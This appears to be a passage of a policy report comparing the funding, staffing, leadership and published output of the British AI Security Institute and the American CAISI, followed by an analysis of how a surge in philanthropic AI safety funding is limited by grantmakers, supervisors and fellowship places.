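The £66 million also excludes the institute's priority access to public supercomputers that cost more than £1.5 billion. Other researchers use these machines too, so only part of that cost belongs to the institute, but dividing its output by its own budget would make its work look cheaper than it is.

Public money cannot give the institute access to a model that its owner refuses to share. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer to Parliament, Narayan (2025) confirmed that companies take part in testing voluntarily. In May 2024, when the institute already had more than 30 technical researchers, Research Professional News reported that a committee of MPs had a "major concern" about its lack of access to developers' future models. An agreement with one reluctant company would probably have helped more then than another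 £10 million.

Access later improved, and DSIT reported in July 2026 that the institute had agreements with the major developers. But its researchers still do not learn how companies train their leading models, and the institute has no power to compel the companies. In November 2024 the institute's leaders welcomed a government plan to put it on a statutory footing. When a member of Parliament asked about such powers in July 2025, Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* that the government believed existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. A company could therefore reduce the institute's output by withdrawing cooperation, even if the institute's budget stayed the same. The institute could still test the company's models after their public release.

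The effect of political support is especially hard to separate from that of the money because both came from the prime minister's interest. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, told The New York Times that the institute grew out of a 2023 meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. His interest led to the budget and probably also made the companies more willing to cooperate. The same money from a less interested government might have achieved much less.

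The institute kept its funding when Labour replaced Sunak's government in 2024. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* quotes Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, who warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months. Its effects will therefore overlap with those of the £120 million announced in October, so a change in the institute's output in 2027 could come from either.

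## What changed at the American institute, and how does it compare with the British one?

Congress gave the American institute about $10 million a year under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Its leaders, name, mandate and freedom to publish all changed over that period, so most of what happened there must have had causes other than money.

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the British government's AI safety summit. The institute is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department, and it tests AI models and develops guidance on how to test them. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), "super intelligence" is Trump's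 preferred term for AI in general, so the latest name does not imply a narrower subject.

### Funding from Congress

For fiscal 2024, which began in October 2023, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on setting up the institute, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First of Its Kind Funding*. NIST does not seem to have published what the institute actually spent.

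In July 2024 the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the government, added $10 million, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) describes a $10 million loan from the same fund, split across two years, which is presumably the same money. If CAISI has to repay the loan, it is only spending money from its later budgets early.

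Congress did not write a detailed budget for fiscal 2025 and kept NIST's research funding flat. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2025) lists $10.0 million of that funding as planned for AI but does not separate the institute from NIST's other AI work. The $10 million usually given for the institute that year is therefore plausible but not documented.

For fiscal 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Report 119-44* recommended $6 million for CAISI. The final agreement, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, provided at least $55 million for AI research at NIST, including up to $10 million for CAISI. The rest pays for other research at NIST. *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) assigns part of it to the "AI Safety Institute", which by then was CAISI's old name.

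| Fiscal year | Money for the institute | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, announced in July 2024 |
| 2025 | No separate figure | NIST planned to spend $10.0 million on AI |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | $11.0 million by NIST's own count; about $15 million with half of the loan |
| 2027 | Undecided in November 2026 | The administration requested $28.0 million |

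NIST's total budget is a poor guide to these changes. It rose from $1,157 million in fiscal 2025 to $1,847 million in 2026, but $663 million of the 2026 total went to projects that individual members of Congress had chosen. Funding for NIST's own laboratory programmes fell by $13 million.

The 2026 money also came late. Congress approved it in mid-January, three and a half months into the fiscal year, after a record government shutdown. A June 2026 timeline in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows NIST's spending plan for that year as under review in the executive branch.

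### The 2027 budget

The Trump administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million while cutting the laboratory programmes of NIST, its parent agency, by 14%. According to Gates and Szakal, the intended uses of CAISI's budget include testing commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analysing leading Chinese models and helping American AI spread abroad.

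Congress has been more cautious. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish CAISI in law. Transformer reported that the bill authorises $20 million for the center, the most that House budget rules then allowed. Congress still has to provide the money in a separate bill. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the authorisation to $100 million but withdrew it.

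None of these amounts had become law by late November. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, temporary funding was due to expire on 11 December and negotiations were continuing. Temporary funding usually keeps agencies near the previous year's level, so CAISI's funding had probably changed little by the start of December.

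### How many staff left in 2025?

In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, which would leave the AI Safety Institute "gutted". The planned cuts included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of a semiconductor programme, but Axios gave no number for the institute. The prediction was reasonable because the cuts targeted probationary employees, typically those in their first year. Meyer (2025) explained in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was so new.

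NIST as a whole had about 420 fewer employees by May 2025, which Szakal attributed to both voluntary departures and cuts to probationary staff. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) put the loss at more than 700 by early 2026, or about a fifth of the roughly 3,400 people NIST had employed a year earlier. NIST's information technology laboratory lost about 89 people and had 289 left.

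Nobody seems to have published how many of the 700 worked at the AI institute, but the institute survived. In July 2026, two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was still testing leading models. Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety. Transformer also reported that the British institute had more than three times CAISI's staff. The British institute has just over 100 technical staff, so if the same ratio applies to them, CAISI has roughly 30. Without a count from 2024, even an exact figure for 2026 would not show how many people left.

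### Changes of leadership

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, announced her departure in early February 2025, about two weeks before the reports of mass dismissals. The change of president is a more likely reason for her departure than the cuts, but in her farewell message, as Meyer quotes it, she only praised the staff.

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns as director. He had been lead author on OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper and had later worked at Anthropic. The White House removed him four days into the job, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head, and the institute still had no permanent director in November.

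Control has also been moving to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center. Two anonymous former officials separately told ABC News that CAISI's staff had been instructed to report informally to a White House office.

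Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Others told ABC News that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. If both are right, the center could have a larger budget but less freedom to publish.

### Agreements, tests and guidance

The institute reached its first agreements with AI companies before the change of government. In August 2024, NIST announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to cooperate on safety research and testing, though SC Media dates this cooperation to early in the Trump administration. In late 2024, the institute also worked with its British counterpart on pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

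Work with companies expanded under Trump. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and described them as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the agreements without explanation. The removal made it harder for outsiders to tell what the companies had promised, though it did not by itself end the agreements.

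Chinese models became a larger part of the published work. CAISI released evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised the evaluations for revealing security weaknesses that businesses should know about (Budd, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee had asked NIST to assess models from China and other foreign adversaries, so the new emphasis did not come from the White House alone.

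This public record probably exaggerates the change of direction. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI can test them and publish the results without an agreement. CAISI gets unreleased American models through voluntary agreements, and a company that dislikes what CAISI publishes can stop cooperating. CAISI may therefore spend much more time on American models than its publications show.

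The topics of the institute's tests changed less than its name. In its fiscal 2026 report, the Senate committee wanted NIST to prioritize abilities that could cause large-scale catastrophes, for example in cybersecurity and biology. The administration's 2027 request lists similar threats, although it puts spreading American AI first.

CAISI has also started working on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Almeida reports that in February 2026 it started an initiative with other agencies on standards for agents' security, identity and ability to work together. The House Science Committee later approved a bill that would require standards for agents and have CAISI follow trends in AI systems that do AI research. The bill would bring CAISI closer to the British institute's work on autonomy and control, but Congress has not passed it.

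### The halt to published model assessments

In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed sources described a pause while officials put a new executive order into effect. Congress began asking about the missing assessments in August, and ABC News reported in November that they had not resumed.

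The order, which Trump signed on 2 June, created a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. It gave the job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that CISA had lost a third of its staff and that the White House proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million. The administration was therefore shrinking CISA while giving it part of the testing and asking for more money for CAISI.

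There is a reasonable case for secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer networks could help attackers. The NSA also has expertise that a standards agency lacks. Budd accepted the need for the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, because companies and outside researchers use its findings. The Senate committee had also told NIST, in a report that did not have the force of law, to publish regular unclassified assessments of what AI systems could do. The administration stopped the publications within a year.

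CAISI no longer publishes the results of its own tests, but it still helps others test models, so ABC News's description of it as having stopped publishing its research is too broad. In October, Scale, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, released a benchmark for chemistry risks through a partnership with the center (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). The following month, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people with harmful tasks.

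The institute's funding was not cut when it stopped publishing assessments. If we measure what $10 million buys by counting published assessments, output fell to zero in the second half of 2026, even though the testing continued. The government still gets the results, but other researchers cannot check them or build on them.

### CAISI's part in the 2026 decisions

In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer found that CAISI was only peripherally involved in both decisions. Fall received a briefing on what the blocked Anthropic model could do, and CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, but the results had little influence on what happened.

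The Commerce Department formally decided to block the Anthropic models. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the president, including David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

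The companies' own safety documents also suggest that CAISI had less influence than the British institute. The documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found, though CAISI may have reported some privately.

Much of this account depends on one publication, Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). That is a reason for some caution about Transformer's argument for strengthening CAISI, though anyone can check the companies' public documents.

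### The case for a larger budget

In April 2026, 26 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the House Appropriations Committee to increase NIST's AI funding as well as CAISI's. They argued that the government cannot regulate AI well without reliable tests and standards, and that NIST has a long record of impartial work on both. They also appealed to American competitiveness, which may persuade legislators who care less about safety. But they did not name an amount or estimate how many more models CAISI could test with the money. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has also called for more money for the center.

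Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, expected only modest gains from $20 million, with CAISI able to do "a little bit better, and a little bit more" of its present work. Transformer objects that even a budget as large as the British institute's might not give CAISI the authority to do its job, since neither companies nor other agencies have to act on its results. Events in 2026 support this objection. CAISI had apparently tested the Anthropic model before the government blocked it, and another test would not have given Fall more influence over the president's advisers.

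More money could still help CAISI find weaknesses it now misses, which companies can fix without government action. CAISI would also need permission to hire. Obernolte proposed and then withdrew an amendment that would have let the center hire enough technical experts for its work, which suggests that staffing rules have also been an obstacle.

### Comparing the two institutes

Published comparisons of the two budgets differ. ABC News reported that the British budget was about eight times the American one, while Transformer reported that it was almost six times as large. Both are about right. At an assumed $1.33 to the pound, Britain's £60 million for 2026/27 is $80 million, or eight times CAISI's $10 million. The £66 million for 2025/26 is $88 million, or 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million when half of the loan is included.

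| Year | British allocation | American funding | Studies, tests and tools on the British blog | American model evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | No separate figure | Up to $10 million, plus the loan | 11 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, with the British institute |
| 2025 | £66 million | About $10 million | 23 | DeepSeek |
| 2026 | £60 million | $10 million to $15 million | 31 by late October | DeepSeek V4 Pro; none reported after the June halt |

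A ratio of the last two columns would be meaningless because the British column counts all kinds of technical posts, while the American one gives the main published model evaluations.

The British institute has almost six times the American institute's money and more than three times its staff, so it spends a little under twice as much per employee. This does not necessarily mean it pays higher salaries, because it also funds outside researchers.

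Comparing the two countries removes some confounders, because both institutes study the same leading models, most of them American, and public concern about AI grew in both countries at the same time. The British institute published its findings on Mythos in April and continued to publish tests after the American halt in June 2026, so models had not become too dangerous for any government to discuss in public. The American decision to stop publishing was therefore political, though perhaps defensible.

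The comparison is much less useful for estimating the effect of money. Difference-in-differences requires a change in funding, and the American budget hardly changed between 2024 and 2026. That leaves only a comparison of levels, where any other difference between the two institutes could also explain the result.

Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model, but the American government can restrict companies directly, as it did with export controls, so companies have more reason to pay attention to the White House than to CAISI. Unlike the British institute, CAISI is supposed to help its country's AI companies compete abroad as well as test their products. Britain pays technical staff a special allowance, while CAISI has had trouble keeping even a director. Both institutes withhold sensitive results, but only the American one has had to stop publishing model assessments altogether.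 A new British government largely kept its institute's leadership and direction, whereas the change of president in the United States led to a new name, new priorities and closer political control.

The two institutes also affect each other. They have agreed to share research and testing, so some of the British output may depend on American work. If companies now rely more on British testers because CAISI has so little influence, the British figures will rise for a reason unrelated to British funding, and the gap between the two institutes will overstate the effect of the extra money.

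If Congress gives CAISI $20 million or more for fiscal 2027, that will be the first large increase in the center's regular budget. The effect should appear in hiring and in the number of models tested. Published assessments would be a poor measure of the effect while the June instruction stands.

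## What limits the response when money grows faster than the field?

The FTX Future Fund gave AI safety an estimated $32 million in half a year. In August 2026 alone, the field's largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $352 million, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Whether so much money produces more research depends on how much the field can absorb.

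### How large is the inflow?

The totals in the first two columns of numbers below come from one compilation of funders' figures from 2026. The funders' own statements support only part of these totals.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Funders' own statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | $351 million in 2025; over $1 billion on track for 2026 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Over $50 million in 2025, for all its causes |
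| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Over $130 million in 2026, for four causes |

The $400 million figure for Coefficient Giving is the sum of public grants from two of its funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million is probably better, although it may cover a slightly different set of grants.

Longview advises wealthy donors. Its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* shows that the 2025 total included work on nuclear weapons. The compilation's $350 million figure for 2026 is an extrapolation, about double the $177 million rise in a running total on Longview's website in the first half of the year. One or two unusually large grants could make the figure far too high.

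The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave money away in 2025. *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) lists $40.5 million for 208 community organisations, so the zero is correct only for AI safety. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. An even split across the four areas would give model safety about $33 million. The $250 million is again roughly double what the foundation had announced by the middle of the year.

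Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is the only 2026 figure that comes from a funder's own count. Adding the other two figures would bring the total to $1.6 billion, but that would include money for other causes. It would probably also count some grants twice, because Longview mostly recommends grants that other donors pay for, and Coefficient Giving also advises dozens of outside funders.

These totals are not directly comparable with the $32 million from FTX in 2022 or the $80 million that three funders gave in 2023. They cover more kinds of work, including computer security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and supporting people in the field). They also count commitments, some of which will pay for several years of work. Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three. If both spend evenly, about $58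 million of that $138 million will pay for work in the first year.

Coefficient Giving's own figures are more consistent. Its commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and should reach at least $1 billion in 2026, which would be a sixfold increase in two years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026, about the same as in 2023.

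Much more money may come from Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) valued Anthropic's charitable fund, employee pledges and matching gifts at about $144 billion. The founders' personal pledges would add $112 billion at the initial share price, but they are not binding. Nobody has announced how much of this will go to AI safety, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Each one-dollar change in the share price also changes the total by about $1.6 billion, which is more than Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in a year.

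### When the budget doubles and the workforce doesn't

Suppose a field spends $100 million a year on 400 people, or $250,000 each. Of that, $150,000 is pay, $50,000 is compute and $50,000 covers everything else. Its budget then doubles to $200 million, but the number of qualified people rises by only a quarter, to 500. At the old cost per person they need $125 million, which leaves $75 million. If the field puts all of that into one use, the result is one of the following:

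| Use of the remaining $75 million | Result |
|---|---|
| Higher pay | Average pay doubles from $150,000 to $300,000 |
| Compute | Compute per person rises from $50,000 to $200,000 |
| Reserves | The field saves about seven months of spending |
| Weaker projects | The field employs 300 more people, who would not have met the old standard |

If the money raises salaries but attracts nobody new, the field does 25% more work for twice the money. If it goes to the 300 weaker candidates and each achieves half as much as a qualified person, they add the equivalent of 150 people, and output rises by 63%. Lowering the standard can therefore be better, provided the weaker projects do no harm and don't take up the best people's time.

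Reserves add no research in the first year, but they would have helped in November 2022, when grantees suddenly lost their funding. Extra compute may add a lot of research or very little, depending on whether researchers had experiments they couldn't afford to run. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to ask for more compute and higher salaries, so some of the new money is going to both.

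### Grantmakers' time

Grantmakers first have to decide who gets the money, and they were already short of time when funding was scarce. In 2023 Open Philanthropy had one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants. The Long-Term Future Fund relied on part-time managers who typically gave it three to ten hours a week. The fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, and half of its applicants waited more than 29 days for an answer. Five managers left in about three years, mostly to concentrate on other work, and then the chair also stepped down.

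The fund had trouble replacing its managers because the people best able to judge alignment research usually preferred to do the research themselves. Hiring less experienced managers did not clearly help, since the chair then had to read more of the applications again.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving, estimated that a new grantmaker there would move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At those rates, distributing the increase of about $650 million between 2025 and 2026 would take 7 to 22 more grantmakers. Only a few dozen work on AI safety worldwide, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026). Coefficient Giving extended its application deadline because too few people had applied, and it often hires fewer people than planned.

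An employer writing a job advertisement has an obvious reason to stress how much the job matters. The advertisement also describes the effect of a missing grantmaker as money sitting in an account for another year, which is a delay rather than a loss. How much the delay matters depends on how soon one expects very powerful AI.

Coefficient Giving has responded by making larger grants with fewer checks. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute, led by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, to interest top mathematicians in AI safety. Faster decisions let each grantmaker move more money, but grantmakers may miss problems that a longer investigation would have found.

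The shortage also affects which projects get money. Renewing a large grant to a known organisation takes little time per dollar, so established groups can expand quickly. Coefficient Giving also wants its staff to identify organisations the field lacks and recruit founders for them, which takes far more time. It closed an open call for proposals to free up time for this work. A newcomer with an unusual idea may therefore find it harder to apply in 2026 than in 2022, when FTX gave more than 100 regrantors their own budgets.

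### Experienced supervisors

A new grant can pay for junior researchers, but someone has to supervise them. The training programme MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that even organisations with money could not expand quickly, because each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before quality falls. Employers therefore looked for people who could work almost independently from the start. Some larger organisations had room for more staff but could not get the posts through their own bureaucracy.

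These are impressions from interviews, and a programme that trains junior researchers has an interest in how employers see them. But the number of people in training supports the conclusion. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. The highest count of the whole field in 2025 was about 1,100 full-time equivalents. If 80% of 2,000 fellows wanted to stay, the field would have to more than double in a year to employ them all. The true gap is smaller, because some people complete more than one fellowship and the count misses many academics, but it is probably still large.

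AI tools may worsen the shortage of senior people. Interviewees told MATS that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior ones often accept it. They expected less demand within two to five years for juniors who mainly carry out other people's plans. But if AI agents can run more of the research themselves, as they did in Anthropic's work on weak-to-strong generalisation, a senior researcher with a large compute budget may need fewer junior colleagues. The number of qualified people would then limit output less than in the example above.

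### Places in training programmes

MATS has grown, but its acceptance rate has fallen. Kidd, who runs it, once gave the rate as about 15%. For the summer 2026 programme, MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants, 120 offers and a waiting list of 63, an acceptance rate of 5.5%. Many other fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

Acceptance rates can be low even when there are enough places, because one person may apply to several programmes and some applicants may be unsuitable. Someone who applies to five programmes that each accept 3% of applicants has a 14% chance of at least one offer, if the decisions are independent. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that they are short of applicants who meet their standards.

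Those standards may be excluding good people. At MATS, scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but showed almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. In three cohorts, all the application data combined explained 8% to 34% of the differences in those ratings. Mentors rate only the people MATS accepts, who are more alike than applicants overall, so the application data may be better at screening out weak candidates than these figures suggest.

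A lack of money is probably not why 63 people were left on the MATS waiting list. An extra fellow costs $40,800, according to Kidd, so places for all of them would have cost about $2.6 million, or 0.26% of Coefficient Giving's expected total for the year.

A shortage of mentors is not an obvious explanation either. MATS had 20 mentors for 63 participants in winter 2023–24, and MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 100 mentors for 120 fellows. However, mentors may now share fellows or give each one less time. Guiding a project for three months is also much easier than managing an employee for years, so the employers' shortage of supervisors could persist even if MATS has enough mentors.

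So far there is no sign that expansion has lowered quality. MATS mentors gave fellows average ratings of 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 in all four cohorts before summer 2026. But mentors may compare fellows with others in the same cohort, which would hide a gradual decline. The ratings also predate the largest programme, and MATS has since added a third yearly cohort.

### Company salaries and compute

The new money has not yet raised pay for trainees. In winter 2023–24, MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after feedback from alumni. At $30 an hour, twelve 40-hour weeks come to $14,400. In summer 2026, MATS offered $15,000 for 12 weeks, which is probably less after inflation.

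According to MATS, trainees' compute budgets grew instead, from $12,000 for the 12 weeks of summer 2026 (about $4,300 a month) to $8,000 a month in the autumn. MATS now budgets more for a trainee's compute than for the stipend. This makes sense if hundreds of applicants would accept the existing stipend but cannot do useful experiments without larger models.

Pay probably matters more for senior people, whom AI companies also want to hire. For this reason, Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to offer higher salaries. There seems to be no public data tracking senior pay at AI safety nonprofits over time, so it is unclear whether that pay has risen as quickly as Goolsbee's work on American scientists would suggest.

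Anthropic's sale of shares could help or hurt nonprofits in this competition for staff. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) notes that many Anthropic employees will become millionaires as they sell stock. Some may then feel able to take a lower salary at a nonprofit or start one, and Coefficient Giving is looking for founders among the staff of AI companies. But most employees have a reason to stay until they can sell, and valuable shares also help the company recruit.

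Organizations can spend large sums on compute without hiring anyone, but this does not solve the problem the British institute had in getting access to companies' models.

### New organisations and topics

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the British institute. The grant gives Irving far more money and staff, but it does not increase the number of experienced researchers, and the institute has to replace him.

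Tsimerman's institute is an attempt to recruit from outside the field. The $10 million may attract only a few leading mathematicians if they are as expensive to redirect as the biomedical scientists Myers studied. Recruiting them could still be cheaper than outbidding AI companies for their staff if AI safety needs mathematical ability more than experience with AI.

Money has not produced enough proposals for some topics. In its recruitment appeal, Coefficient Giving lists several projects it would like to fund, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and technology for checking whether parties to an AI agreement comply with it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds a similar gap in computer security. Nearly half of the AI company jobs on a board run by 80,000 Hours required security skills, yet very few programmes train people for this work.

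### Is money still scarce for good projects?

A commenter on the recruitment appeal, who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that a shortage of grantmakers was the main constraint. The commenter named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, including Apollo Research, METR and MATS. Evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund work for only a month or two and still find groups that seem good and short of money. If that method works, Coefficient Giving could adopt it too.

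Coefficient Giving replied with several reasons why a good organisation may still need money. The organisation may want donors other than Coefficient Giving, whose money is the easiest to get. It may have found new uses for money since a recent grant, or be waiting for staff to review its request. Its additional plans may be worthwhile but fall below the funding bar. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

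The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because an organisation waiting for a grant decision can be short of money when its funder is short of grantmakers' time to assess it. They mainly disagree about how much a longer investigation improves the decision. Coefficient Giving said it sometimes had private information that made it less optimistic about a group others had funded. Comparing the later results of quickly and slowly investigated grants would help show how much the extra time matters, but neither funder seems to have published such a comparison.

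Even when total funding grows, money can also be scarce for particular kinds of organisation if a major donor won't support them. Coefficient Giving's main donors have stopped funding some categories of work, as Lightcone found. One evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated in 2024 that groups in such categories faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups did.

The shortage of grantmakers may be partly due to whom funders consider. Coefficient Giving replied that general grantmaking roles often suited people straight out of university, and gave four successful examples. Another commenter noted that all four had studied at Harvard or Oxford.

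### Why this inflow is a poor natural experiment

Funding rose sixfold in two years, but comparing the field before and after can't isolate the effect of the money, because AI progress increased the funding and would also have changed the field without it. Better models make AI companies more valuable, which gives their investors and employees more money to donate. As models improve, more students also come to think AI safety is important, researchers get new systems to study, and governments pay more attention. An increase in applications to MATS could come from the funding or from any of these other changes.

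The donors' wealth is closely tied to AI companies. According to AsiaOne, Coefficient Giving's main donors invested early in Anthropic and moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public.

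The inflow also has no clear starting date, and funders acted before most of it arrived. Coefficient Giving says it expanded partly because its staff came to expect powerful AI sooner and partly to prepare organisations for a possible wave of new donors. Organisations that hired in 2026 because they expected money from Anthropic's employees would have grown before those employees could sell their shares.

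Biosecurity is a possible comparison group for the FTX collapse, but it is much less useful for studying the effects of growth in AI safety funding, because biosecurity funding also grew sharply. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in 2026.

A fall in AI companies' share prices would be just as hard to interpret. When FTX failed, AI companies were expanding and could hire some of the people who lost grants. If AI shares crashed, donors would have less to give while companies were looking for savings, so company jobs would probably make up for less of the lost grant money than in 2022.

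Smaller comparisons within the inflow are more promising. In summer 2026, MATS ranked applicants by a combined score and let roughly the top 600 continue to the last stage. This cut-off resembles the NIH's funding line, but passing it made little difference because people just above it had almost no chance of a place. It would be more useful to compare the 63 people on the waiting list with the fellows who only just received offers. MATS could check how many in each group work on AI safety two years later.
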